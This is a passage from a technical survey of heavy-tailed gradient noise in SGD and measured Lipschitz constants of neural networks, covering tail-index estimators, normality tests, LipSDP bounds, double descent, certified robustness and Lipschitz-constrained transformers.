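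The last row has the opposite error. The noise has a true tail index of 3, so it is far from sub-Gaussian, but its variance is finite, so its sums grow like √K₁ and α̂ is near 2. The estimator can give the true index only if the noise is α-stable.

The other evidence for the α-stable model is also inconclusive. Gaussian noise with unequal variances also has an α̂ that barely depends on mini-batch size, because larger mini-batches shrink every standard deviation by the same factor and leave the ratio in the formula unchanged. This noise also passes the stability test if the parts of the list line up so that the test adds the noise of the same weight in different mini-batches, because adding two parts then multiplies every standard deviation by √2.

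Combining gradient noise from different times in training can lengthen the tail, just as combining coordinates can. If the noise is Gaussian at every step but its size changes a hundredfold during training, a histogram of the whole run has a much longer tail than a Gaussian with the same variance.

### Testing one weight at a time

Gradient noise varies only with the choice of mini-batch, so the relevant data for a sub-Gaussian assumption are the values of one coordinate, or one fixed combination of coordinates, across many mini-batches.

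Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, prove that stochastic gradient noise has finite variance if the inputs have finite fourth moments, as images with bounded pixel values do. The common activation functions are Lipschitz, so each layer's activations have finite variance if its inputs do. The error signals propagated back from the loss also have finite variance. A weight's gradient is the product of an activation and an error signal, and the fourth-moment assumption bounds the variance of this product. By the central limit theorem, the noise then approaches a Gaussian as the mini-batch grows.

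How quickly the noise in mini-batch gradients approaches a Gaussian depends on the gradients of single examples. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the noise's distribution function differs from a Gaussian's by at most a constant times √(kurtosis/b), where b is the number of examples in a mini-batch and the kurtosis is that of a single example's gradient. For the bias of a word that occurs once in 100,000 words, the kurtosis is about 100,000, so the bound is useful only when a mini-batch contains far more than 100,000 words.

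Wu and colleagues then applied the Shapiro–Wilk test of normality to the noise of each weight over 200 or 600 mini-batches of CIFAR-10. In ResNet-56, a deep convolutional network, more than 85% of the weights in each layer passed even with mini-batches of 64 images. In the first layer of AlexNet, 94% passed with mini-batches of 128, close to the 95% expected for exactly Gaussian noise if the test used the usual 5% level. In AlexNet's fourth layer, almost none passed with mini-batches of 64. With mini-batches of 2,048, 74% passed in the test with 200 mini-batches and 56% in the test with 600.

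The gap between 74% and 56% is a reason for caution, since both figures describe the same layer with the same mini-batch size. With more data the test detects smaller departures from normality, so some weights pass only because there is too little data. Weights whose noise was always exactly zero also passed, and Wu and colleagues count these as Gaussian. The 200 mini-batches also provide little evidence about events that occur once in 10,000. The results make infinite variance an unlikely explanation, but they do not give a sub-Gaussian constant.

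Other tests on image models gave similar results. In 2019, Panigrahi and colleagues found that a Gaussian described the noise best for mini-batches of 256 or more, at least early in training. In 2023, Xie, Tang, Sun and Li directly compared the two ways of collecting the data. They usually found power-law tails across the coordinates of one gradient, but usually not in the variation of the noise over mini-batches. They also found that the eigenvalues of the gradient covariance follow a power law, so a few directions have far more noise than the others. Differences of this kind lower α̂ for Gaussian noise.

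Battash, Wolf and Lindenbaum disputed this conclusion in 2024. They argued that α-stable distributions fit the noise better than Gaussians do, even when each parameter has its own α, which avoids assuming that all coordinates have the same distribution. But a better fit does not establish infinite variance, because an α-stable distribution with α slightly below 2 can also fit finite-variance noise with occasional outliers better than a Gaussian does.

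### Language models

The case for long tails is stronger for language models than for image models. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with BERT, a language model trained on Wikipedia and books. For each model, they computed the length of the gradient noise vector in many mini-batches. The lengths were concentrated for ResNet-50 but had a long right tail for BERT. Because each mini-batch contributed one number, unequal variances among the coordinates explain this difference less easily than they explain a low α̂. Zhang and colleagues also fed artificial Gaussian data to both kinds of network and found that the tail depended on the architecture and the data together.

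Rare words are one plausible cause of heavy tails in language modelling. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Zipf's law also produces very unequal variances. The standard deviation of the noise in a word's bias is proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so among 50,000 words it is more than 200 times larger for the most common than for the least common. Experiments that change word frequencies can test the rare-word explanation more directly.

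The most detailed recent measurements are in an appendix to *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Zhang and Lin, 2026). Zhang and Lin trained a 287-million-parameter language model using nanochat, an open-source training program, and measured its gradient noise at eight points during training. They used the same estimator as Şimşekli and colleagues, but applied it to each weight matrix separately, combining all of that matrix's coordinates from 32 mini-batches of 256 text sequences each. They did the same for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with 100 mini-batches of 500 images.

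| Weights | Estimate α̂ |
|---|---|
| nanochat, attention matrices | Near 2 |
| nanochat, first matrix of each feed-forward layer | Slightly lower |
| nanochat, second matrix of each feed-forward layer | 1.18 to 1.27 |
| Convolutional network on CIFAR-10 | 1.12 to 1.25 |

The differences within one language model are so large that a single tail index for the whole network would be misleading. Zhang and Lin present α̂ as descriptive, and it still combines coordinates whose variances may differ. Their rule for choosing K₁ gives 8,192 for the second feed-forward matrix. With that value, by the formula above, independent Gaussian noise would have an α̂ of 1.2 if the root mean square of the standard deviations were 20 times their geometric mean.

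The network's design makes such a ratio plausible, because the inputs of the second feed-forward matrix are squared ReLU outputs. Neurons that are often strongly active can therefore have much noisier gradients than neurons that are mostly off. Distinguishing this effect from true heavy tails would require testing individual weights over many more than 32 mini-batches. An α̂ near 2 also does not prove that the attention matrices have Gaussian noise, since the estimate for the power law with index 3 was also near 2.

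Yu and colleagues studied GPT-2 models trained on web text with nanoGPT, a similar program. They proposed a condition with an exponent p between 1 and 2, under which, for each coordinate,

E|noise|^p ≤ σ₀^p + σ₁^p·|gradient|^p,

where the gradient is the one without noise and σ₀ and σ₁ are constants (not sub-Gaussian ones). Yu and colleagues report that this condition closely matches the noise during training, including its growth with the gradient. Zhang and Lin also found that the noise generally grew with the gradient, although it was nearly constant for some groups of parameters.

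If this condition holds for p = 2, it also holds for every smaller p with the same constants, so it covers both Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise. This makes it a safe assumption for a theorem, but a good match with it does not distinguish between the two or provide evidence of infinite variance.

Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, report evidence of heavy-tailed noise when fine-tuning language models with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to frozen weights. Their algorithm keeps moving through parameter space because it aims to find a range of plausible parameter vectors instead of a single best one. Their noise condition is similar to that of Yu and colleagues, but it lets the noise grow with distance from a reference point. Measurements from different times in such a run should be analyzed separately, because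 their noise may differ in size.

Sahin and colleagues also propose a gradient estimator that tolerates infinite variance. It computes three independent gradients and finds the point with the smallest total distance to them. It then moves that point toward a fourth gradient, stopping when it reaches the gradient or has moved a set distance, whichever comes first. As with the median-of-means, one extreme value among the first three gradients cannot shift the starting point far.

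### Bounded noise and its constant

At fixed parameters, gradient noise on a finite training set is bounded, so its whole distribution cannot follow a true power law, even for BERT or the second feed-forward matrix of the nanochat model. The noise is therefore sub-Gaussian, and the strength of a theorem that assumes this depends on how large the sub-Gaussian constant is.

This boundedness does not extend to a whole training run, because the bound can grow with the parameters. In 2021, Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu showed that SGD can produce heavy-tailed parameters even in linear regression with Gaussian data. Consider one feature x with a standard Gaussian distribution, squared loss u²/2 and a single example per step. If v is the distance of the weight from its best value (with a sign), a step of size α changes v to

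(1 − αx²)v + αx·(label noise).

The factor 1 − αx² is usually less than 1 in absolute value, but an unusually large x makes it much larger. Its mean square is 1 − 2α + 3α², which reaches 1 at α = 2/3. At or slightly above that step size, v settles into a distribution with infinite variance, although gradient descent without noise would converge for any step size below 2. The same can happen with a finite training set, because repeated draws of large x keep multiplying v. The gradient noise grows with v, so it also has a heavy tail over the run, even though it is bounded at every fixed value of v.

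At fixed parameters, neither a tail index nor a test of normality determines the sub-Gaussian constant. For example, the optimal constant for the bias of the word that occurs once in 100,000 is 66 times the standard deviation. If the words in each mini-batch are independent draws, averaging over b words divides both quantities by √b, so their ratio is the same for every mini-batch size. A mini-batch of 100 million words contains the rare word about 1,000 times, and its noise would pass a Shapiro–Wilk test on 200 mini-batches about as often as Gaussian noise would. The constant in a theorem that needs sub-Gaussian noise would still have to be 66 times the standard deviation.

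## Measured Lipschitz constants of trained networks

A trained network's weights are all known, so its Lipschitz constant can in principle be calculated, whereas the whole tail of a loss can't be determined from a sample. Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. Researchers instead calculate upper and lower bounds.

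### Bounds from above and below

For a network with one output, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the input is the maximum length of its input gradient. With several outputs, the *Jacobian* matrix replaces the gradient, and its norm is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. The norm at any single input is therefore a lower bound on the constant, and researchers usually take the largest norm they find on a data set. By the composition rule, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound.

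The product of the layers' norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose two hidden neurons compute ReLU(10x₁) and ReLU(x₂), and the output is the first plus 10 times the second. The first layer has norm 10 and the second has norm √101, so the product is about 100.5. But the first layer scales up only x₁ and the second scales up only the neuron that depends on x₂, so neither input is multiplied by 10 twice. The gradient is longest when both inputs are positive, where it equals (10, 10), so the true constant is √200, or about 14.1.

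In this example, rescaling removes the whole error. ReLU(10x₁) equals 10·ReLU(x₁), so we can move the factor of 10 from the first layer to the second without changing the function. This makes the layer norms 1 and 14.1, and their product is the exact Lipschitz constant. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, used an optimiser to find the best rescaling of a three-layer network trained on MNIST. The product fell from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds.

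No rescaling tightens the product bound when neurons cannot be active together. Kuang and colleagues give the example ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)), which is zero for every x although the product of the layer constants is a million.

### Semidefinite programs

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) tightens the upper bound with a method called LipSDP, which uses a property of ReLU that the product of norms leaves out. If a neuron's input changes by a, its output changes by some amount b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) ≥ 0.

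Take a network with one hidden layer, with weight matrices W and V. Let c be a change in the input, so that the neurons' inputs change by a = Wc. LipSDP looks for nonnegative numbers λᵢ, one per neuron, and the smallest ρ such that for every c and b,

|Vb|² + 2 Σ λᵢbᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ ρ|c|².

For real ReLU neurons the sum is never negative, so the squared change in the output, |Vb|², is at most ρ|c|², and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. This search is a *semidefinite program*, a convex optimisation problem that standard software solves to its global minimum. On the MNIST network of Kuang and colleagues, a faster layer-by-layer version gave a bound of 17.88 in just under five minutes, so rescaling alone had achieved more than half of the improvement.

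The program doesn't use the biases, which determine where each neuron switches on. The function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because both neurons switch on at zero and their slopes partly cancel. If the second neuron switches on at x = 1 instead, the slope between 0 and 1 is 3. Both networks have the same weights, so a method that ignores biases can't give either a bound below 3. The product of the layers' norms gives a bound of 5.1.

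Fazlyab and colleagues' comparison on MNIST networks does not establish their claim that the LipSDP bounds nearly coincide with the true Lipschitz constant. They use the norm of the product of all the weight matrices as a lower bound, but this is the constant of the network without its activations, which can exceed that of the network itself. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has a constant of 1, but removing the activations gives 2x, which has a constant of 2. LipSDP also gives 2, because its inequalities allow every neuron to pass on its input unchanged. The supposed lower bound and the LipSDP bound can therefore agree when both are too high.

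In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli and colleagues (2020) showed with a counterexample that the most accurate variant of LipSDP is not a valid upper bound. This variant adds a constraint for each pair of neurons, which treats the difference between them as a single neuron. Suppose one ReLU neuron's input rises from 1 to 2 while another's rises from −3 to −1. The difference between their inputs falls by 1, but the difference between their outputs rises by 1, which violates the constraint. The variants with one λ per neuron or per layer don't have this problem.

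Computing time limits the valid variants to fairly small networks. With one λ per neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 neurons and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses analytical solutions of the matrix inequality to handle larger networks. For image classifiers such as AlexNet, Virmaux and Scaman found that upper bounds remained extremely large even with a refinement that sometimes reduced the product by a factor of eight. They left open whether the true constants are also that large.

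### The gap between the bounds

The most extensive measurements are by Khromov and Singh (2024), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on data sets ranging from MNIST1D, which has 4,000 training signals of 40 numbers each, to ImageNet. They also trained vision transformers, which apply self-attention to patches of an image, but could compute only lower bounds for these because self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant.

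Training raised both bounds. In a fully connected network with 256 hidden neurons, the largest gradient on the MNIST1D training set grew 63-fold and the product of layer norms grew 66-fold. With 65,536 hidden neurons, they grew 40-fold and 10-fold. Even at this width, the starting network is a poor guide to the final constant, although some theories treat very wide networks as almost linear around their starting parameters. Some of the growth could come from cross-entropy loss, which can keep falling as the scores get larger, but Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with squared loss.

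In deep networks, the upper and lower bounds are so far apart that the upper bound is almost meaningless. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was already about 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between the bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude.

Khromov and Singh argue that the lower bound is much closer to the true Lipschitz constant, at least near the data. To check this directly in two dimensions, they trained a small network on 45 points from three overlapping classes until it classified every point correctly. The largest gradient was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 on a grid of a million points, while the product of norms was 389.1. The gradient was largest along the boundaries between classes, and some training points were close to those boundaries.

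A grid is impossible for ImageNet, where each input has 150,528 numbers. Khromov and Singh instead took the 1,000 training images with the largest gradients in ResNet-18 and averaged them in pairs. The gradients at these averages were larger than at ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. The search covered only blends of real images, and even on real images the largest gradient kept growing as more images were included. It averaged 220 on random subsets of 50,000 images and 249 on subsets of 200,000, and was about 279 on the full training set of 1.2 million.

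We need further assumptions to say anything about regions without data. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka, 2021) bounds the slope there if the pattern of active neurons can be written as a combination of the patterns at training points, and if those patterns have stopped changing. Without such assumptions, a worst-case guarantee still has to use the upper bound, even if it is loose. The slopes near the data are more relevant for predicting average error on new images.

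### Width, label noise and test error

As a network gets wider, its Lipschitz constant may first rise and then fall. The table shows the largest gradient on the training set for one series of convolutional networks that Khromov and Singh trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The width is the number of channels in the first layer.

| Width | Parameters | Largest input gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,985 | 148 |
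| 7 | 19,271 | 634 |
| 10 | 38,870 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,340 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,410 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,080 | 106 |

The peak is near the width, between 11 and 12, at which the number of parameters equals the number of training images. Test loss often follows the same pattern, known as *double descent*. It is highest when a network is only just large enough to fit the training data, and falls again as the network grows. A larger network has more ways to fit the same points than one that can barely fit them, including some with gentler slopes.

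The effect of label noise on the Lipschitz constant depends on the network's width. Khromov and Singh shuffled between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 labels. At a given width, more shuffling raised the constant while the network could still fit the labels, and lowered it after that. They explain the fall with an extreme case in which the labels, −1 and 1, are pure noise and the network is too small to memorise them. Its best prediction is then 0 everywhere, which has a Lipschitz constant of 0. The widest networks fitted random labels with smaller constants than narrower ones did. This is consistent with the law of robustness, whose lower bound on the constant of a network that fits noise falls as the number of parameters grows.

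In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) independently found the same rise and fall. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet-18s of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the labels randomised and no explicit regularisation. They measured the root-mean-square gradient over the training points rather than the largest. This average, the product of layer norms and the test error all peaked near the width at which the networks first fitted all the training data. The average also followed test error in vision transformers.

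This result conflicts with generalization bounds that assume one fixed Lipschitz constant for networks of every width. In the table above, the constant changes sevenfold between widths 10 and 40, so a bound with a single L is either invalid at the peak or far too loose for wide networks. An earlier theorem by Ma and Ying bounds the gradients by a quantity proportional to the number of parameters, which keeps rising where the measured constant falls. The experiments do not show that a small constant causes good generalization, since width also changes many other properties of a network.

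Gamba and colleagues also connect gradients in the input to gradients in the parameters. Let δ be the gradient of the output with respect to the first layer's pre-activations, and let W be that layer's weight matrix. The gradient with respect to W has norm |δ||x|, and the gradient with respect to the input x is Wᵀδ, whose norm is at most ‖W‖|δ|. So if small changes to the weights barely affect the output at x, small changes to x barely affect it either, unless W is large or x is small. In their experiments, the average curvature of the training loss in the parameters peaked at about the same width as the input gradients.

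### Attention at a particular input

The slope of self-attention at a particular input can be much smaller than the worst case for inputs of that size. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound this slope by

‖V‖·(‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖s),

where V and A are the learned matrices as before, the rows of X are the token vectors, P contains the attention weights, and s is the largest slope of softmax for any token. If a token's two largest attention weights are p and q, the slope of softmax is at most p(1 − p + q). This is 0.5 when attention splits evenly between two tokens, but only 0.02 when one token gets 99% of it and another 1%. It is 0.01 when attention is spread evenly over 100 tokens.

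For 100 tokens of length at most 10, with ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, the worst-case bound of Castin and colleagues is 3,470. If every token puts 99% of its attention on one token and 1% on another, the new bound is at most about 410. If a token splits its attention evenly between two others, the new bound can reach 10,000, worse than the old one.

Which bound is better therefore depends on the actual attention weights. On 1,000 ImageNet images in ViT-L, a large vision transformer, the formula for the slope of softmax exceeded the exact value by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the best previous formula. Yudin and colleagues report that their bound for the whole attention block was also tighter than earlier ones on several vision models. The bound applies to one block near one input, so it gives no guarantee for a whole transformer on unchecked inputs.

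### Whether the target is Lipschitz

A network with a small Lipschitz constant can be accurate only if a slowly changing function can fit the target. In classification, this requires some distance between the classes, because the scores must change enough from one class to the next to switch the predicted label.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured that distance in four image data sets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the smallest distance between training images of different classes with the size of the perturbations researchers usually allow in *adversarial attacks*, which are small changes to an image chosen to cause a wrong prediction. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet's classes.

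| Data set | Usual perturbation | Smallest distance between classes | Sufficient Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 9.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 21 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 11 |

The last two distances exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every row, the distance is at least three times the perturbation. The distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger than these.

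The last column follows from a short proof. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. A classifier can score each class by the image's distance to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and predict the class with the lowest score. Moving the image by a distance d changes each score by at most d/r, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. The image's own class has a score of 0 and every other class has a score of at least 2. A perturbation of less than r changes each score by less than 1, so it can't change the prediction.

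Ordinary training does not find such a classifier. A network that Yang and colleagues trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10 classified 93.8% of test images correctly but none under attack, and its average local Lipschitz constant around test images was 426. TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the output near the training images, reduced this constant to 13. Accuracy under attack rose to 48.6%, while ordinary accuracy fell to 84.5%. (These constants add up the changes in all ten scores, so they are not directly comparable with the 9.4 in the table.)

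The TRADES network was about 91% accurate under attack on its training images, so most of its errors were failures to generalize. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalize, and that the amount of training data is important.

A sample can be separated even when the whole distribution is not, or when the classes cannot be learned. Suppose we generate 50,000 noise images the size of CIFAR-10's, with each of the 3,072 values independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and label them by coin toss. Any two of these images will almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in at least one value. By the argument above, a classifier with a constant of about 2.2 fits all the labels and resists perturbations of up to 0.45, yet it is right on only half of new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their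 measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the distribution. The distances to test images are better evidence, because they show that close pairs from different classes are rare among images not used for training. But a test set of 10,000 images can easily contain no examples of pairs that are rarer still.

### Smoothness along the path of training

Theorems about gradient descent usually assume the loss has one smoothness constant β for all parameter values, but measurements during training show that the curvature of the loss changes with the gradient and the step size.

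In 2020, Zhang, He, Sra and Jadbabaie measured the local smoothness of a recurrent language model during training and found that it tended to be larger where the gradient was larger. They proposed to replace the fixed constant with the condition

curvature ≤ L₀ + L₁ × (length of the gradient).

The function exp(w) satisfies Zhang and colleagues' condition with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 1, because its slope and curvature are equal. Both rise from 1 at w = 0 to about 1,100 at w = 7, so a step size safe for the steepest part of this range is about a thousand times smaller than necessary at the flattest part. Gradient clipping avoids this by shortening steps only where the gradient is large. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their condition, clipping can converge faster than gradient descent with a fixed step size.

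Later work loosened the condition. In 2022, Crawshaw and colleagues found that the relation differed between the coordinates of transformers, and gave each coordinate its own L₀ and L₁. In 2023, Li and colleagues proved convergence when curvature grows faster than linearly but slower than quadratically with the gradient's length.

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues reported that the step size influences the curvature of the loss. They trained networks by gradient descent on the full training set and tracked the *sharpness*, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. On a quadratic loss with curvature a, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa, so the iterates diverge if a exceeds 2/η. The networks' sharpness typically rose to about 2/η (100 for η = 0.02) and then stayed near that value. The loss then went up and down from step to step but still fell over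 longer periods, although the classical theory guarantees neither stability nor progress at this sharpness.

Damian, Nichani and Lee explained in 2022 why training does not diverge. When the parameters start to oscillate along the sharpest direction, the third-order terms of the loss push them towards regions of lower sharpness, which damps the oscillation.

The limit also depends on the optimiser. With momentum of 0.9, it is 3.8/η instead of 2/η. Adam rescales each coordinate of the gradient, and Cohen and colleagues found in 2022 that the sharpness after this rescaling settles near 38/η at the usual settings. With small mini-batches, the sharpness of the full loss often stays well below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano found in 2024 that the curvature of each mini-batch's loss in the direction of its own gradient, averaged over mini-batches, settles near 2/η instead.

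The gradient often shrinks while sharpness rises towards 2/η, which is the reverse of the relation that Zhang and colleagues observed. Their inequality can still hold, but where the gradient is close to zero, L₀ must be at least about 2/η, so it depends on the step size.

This makes it hard to choose a step size from a measured β. A run with η = 0.02 might give a measured β of about 100. Reducing η to 0.002 for safety could then let the sharpness rise to as much as 1,000 on the new path, which again leaves no margin.

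## Experiments that change the tails or the Lipschitz constant

A measured constant may be a by-product of training, as the sharpness near 2/η is, so it can accompany good performance without causing it. Some researchers have therefore directly limited a network's Lipschitz constant, added or removed gradient noise, or replaced Gaussian inputs with heavy-tailed ones.

### What a Lipschitz limit restricts

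Limiting the Lipschitz constant of a classifier's scores does not restrict which decisions it can make. Dividing all the scores by the network's Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz and leaves every decision unchanged. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues use this argument in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022) against the common view that 1-Lipschitz networks are too inexpressive for classification. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels. The argument doesn't extend to regression, where the size of the output matters.

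The limit does restrict the size of the scores. If the sign of a 1-Lipschitz score f(x) gives the predicted label, no perturbation shorter than |f(x)| can change the prediction. This certifies each prediction's robustness, but it also means that an input at distance 0.2 from the decision boundary can't have a score above 0.2 in absolute value.

When scores are small, the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−τyf(x))) with the usual multiplier τ = 1 gives correct and incorrect examples similar weight. Its gradient with respect to the score has magnitude 0.45 for an example with a correct score of 0.2 and 0.55 for one with a wrong score of the same size. Training then mostly increases the average margin, even if that leaves some examples misclassified. At τ = 100, nearly all the gradient comes from the errors. Béthune and colleagues prove that, as τ approaches zero, the best classifier is the one with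 the highest average certificate, counting errors as negative. Its error rate can be close to 50% even when the classes don't overlap.

A small 1-Lipschitz network trained with a suitable loss reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Raising the loss parameter τ increased accuracy but reduced certified robustness. It also raises the Lipschitz constant of the loss, so if τ has to be 100, limiting the network's Lipschitz constant to 1 does not improve a contraction bound.

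*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* supports the claim about the loss by training one 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with two different losses. With a loss that did not depend on the overall scale of the scores, the network reached 93.2% accuracy, but none of its test predictions was certified against perturbations of length 0.14. With a loss that rewarded larger scores, accuracy fell to 76.8%, and 61.7% of test images were both correctly classified and certified.

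### Why robust learning can need more data

The same paper found that 1-Lipschitz networks can reach almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even for perturbations of length 1. Certified accuracy on test images was much lower. Doubling the training set raised it by about 5 percentage points, while more training on the same images helped much less.

A theorem in the paper shows how much harder robust learning can be than ordinary learning. Suppose an input has 22 features that are each 1 or −1 at random, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. A 23rd feature equals 0.01 times the label. An ordinary classifier can predict the label perfectly from this feature. But a perturbation of length 0.01 can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function from the other 22. Those features have about 4.2 million possible combinations, and 50,000 examples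 cover at most 1.2% of them. On average over all such functions, no learning method can exceed 50.6% robust accuracy, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

To see whether CIFAR-10 has similar features, the researchers kept only some of its principal components, which are the directions in which the images vary, ordered from most to least variation. Removing the first 512 components left only 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached 85% test accuracy, but a 1-Lipschitz network could certify only 9% of its training images. With only the first 16 components, which contain 72% of the variance, a 1-Lipschitz network reached 64% certified accuracy on the training images but only 31% on test images. Much of what generalizes easily in CIFAR-10 therefore varies too little for a robust classifier to use.

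### Transformers with enforced bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the Lipschitz constant of language models. After every training step, they reduced any weight matrix that could stretch a vector by more than a set factor, measuring vectors by the root mean square of their coordinates. They compared several methods, including *spectral normalization*, which scales down the whole matrix, and *spectral capping*, which reduces only the largest singular values (the factors by which the matrix stretches its principal directions). The soft version of spectral capping applies x − ax³ to every singular value x, then applies x + ax³ to the result. With a = 0.1, this lowers a singular value of 1 to 0.973 but changes one of 0.1 by less than a millionth.

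Capping works well with Muon, an optimizer that gives the update to each matrix a fixed maximum stretch, because the cap can then be just strong enough to offset the update. The architecture also had to change:

- Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalization and instead kept the inputs to self-attention bounded by limiting the embeddings and weights.
- They divided the attention scores by the number of coordinates in a key vector, instead of its square root.
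- They replaced each residual layer with a weighted average of its input and its branch, giving the branch weight 1/N in a network of N layers.

The last change matters because each ordinary residual layer with a 1-Lipschitz branch can double the bound, which reaches 4,096 after twelve layers, whereas the average keeps it at 1. But if each branch has a constant of 100, the bound after twelve averaged layers is still about 4 × 10¹¹.

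The table shows how often models with 145 million parameters predicted the next token of internet text correctly.

| Constraint | Maximum stretch | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
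| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (standard architecture) | No limit | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

A constrained model matched the baseline only with a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is useless as a guarantee, and with four times as much training data. The weight limit still helped in practice, because the modified architecture diverged without it. On one large batch, the largest activation was 160 in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ and 148,480 in the baseline.

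The table shows how much limiting the weights hurts performance in this particular design, not that accurate language models need a large Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues controlled an upper bound on the constant, and the small activations suggest that this bound is very loose. Rescaling the final scores could also make any constrained model 1-Lipschitz without changing its most likely next token, although its log loss would be much worse.

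Smaller models did better. A transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline, but the two also differed in size, optimizer and training length. On CIFAR-10, two fully connected networks with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8 had the same accuracy, about 45%, but the one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under adversarial attack.

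### Adding heavy-tailed noise

Researchers used the α-stable model of gradient noise to predict that heavy tails help SGD find wide valleys of the loss. Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021) tested this in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-Tailed Noise* by making light-tailed noise heavier-tailed.

They first checked the noise in their image classifiers at the beginning, middle and end of training. They used four diagnostics: quantile plots, the average excess over a rising threshold, the Hill estimator of the tail index, and the power-law fit of Clauset and colleagues. All four indicated light tails. In the quantile plots, the tail fell between a Gaussian and a log-normal, so it was lighter than any power law but not necessarily sub-Gaussian.

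They then multiplied samples of the noise by a random factor with a tail index of 1.4, added the result to the gradient, and clipped the update. According to their theory, clipping should help because it keeps SGD in wide valleys for longer but hardly delays its escape from narrow ones. If no step can be longer than b, SGD needs at least three large jumps to leave a valley whose edge is 2.5b away. For noise with a tail index of 1.2 and a step size of 0.001, the time to escape is of order 4,000 steps if one jump is enough, 16,000 if it takes two, and 63,000 if it takes three.

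The next table gives the results for VGG11, a convolutional network, averaged over five runs. Sharpness here means the average change in training loss after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to the weights.

| Training method | SVHN accuracy | SVHN sharpness | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large mini-batches | 82.9% | 0.694 | 69.4% | 2.043 |
| Small mini-batches | 85.9% | 0.037 | 74.4% | 0.050 |
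| Small, with clipping | 85.9% | 0.041 | 74.4% | 0.039 |
| Small, with heavy-tailed noise | 38.9% | 0.012 | 40.5% | 2.046 |
| Small, with both | 88.4% | 0.005 | 75.9% | 0.037 |

Combining heavy-tailed noise with clipping gave the best accuracy. The noise without clipping gave very poor accuracy, even with a step size a tenth as large and five times as many steps. On SVHN, the unclipped noise also gave lower sharpness than ordinary training, so a flat minimum does not guarantee good accuracy.

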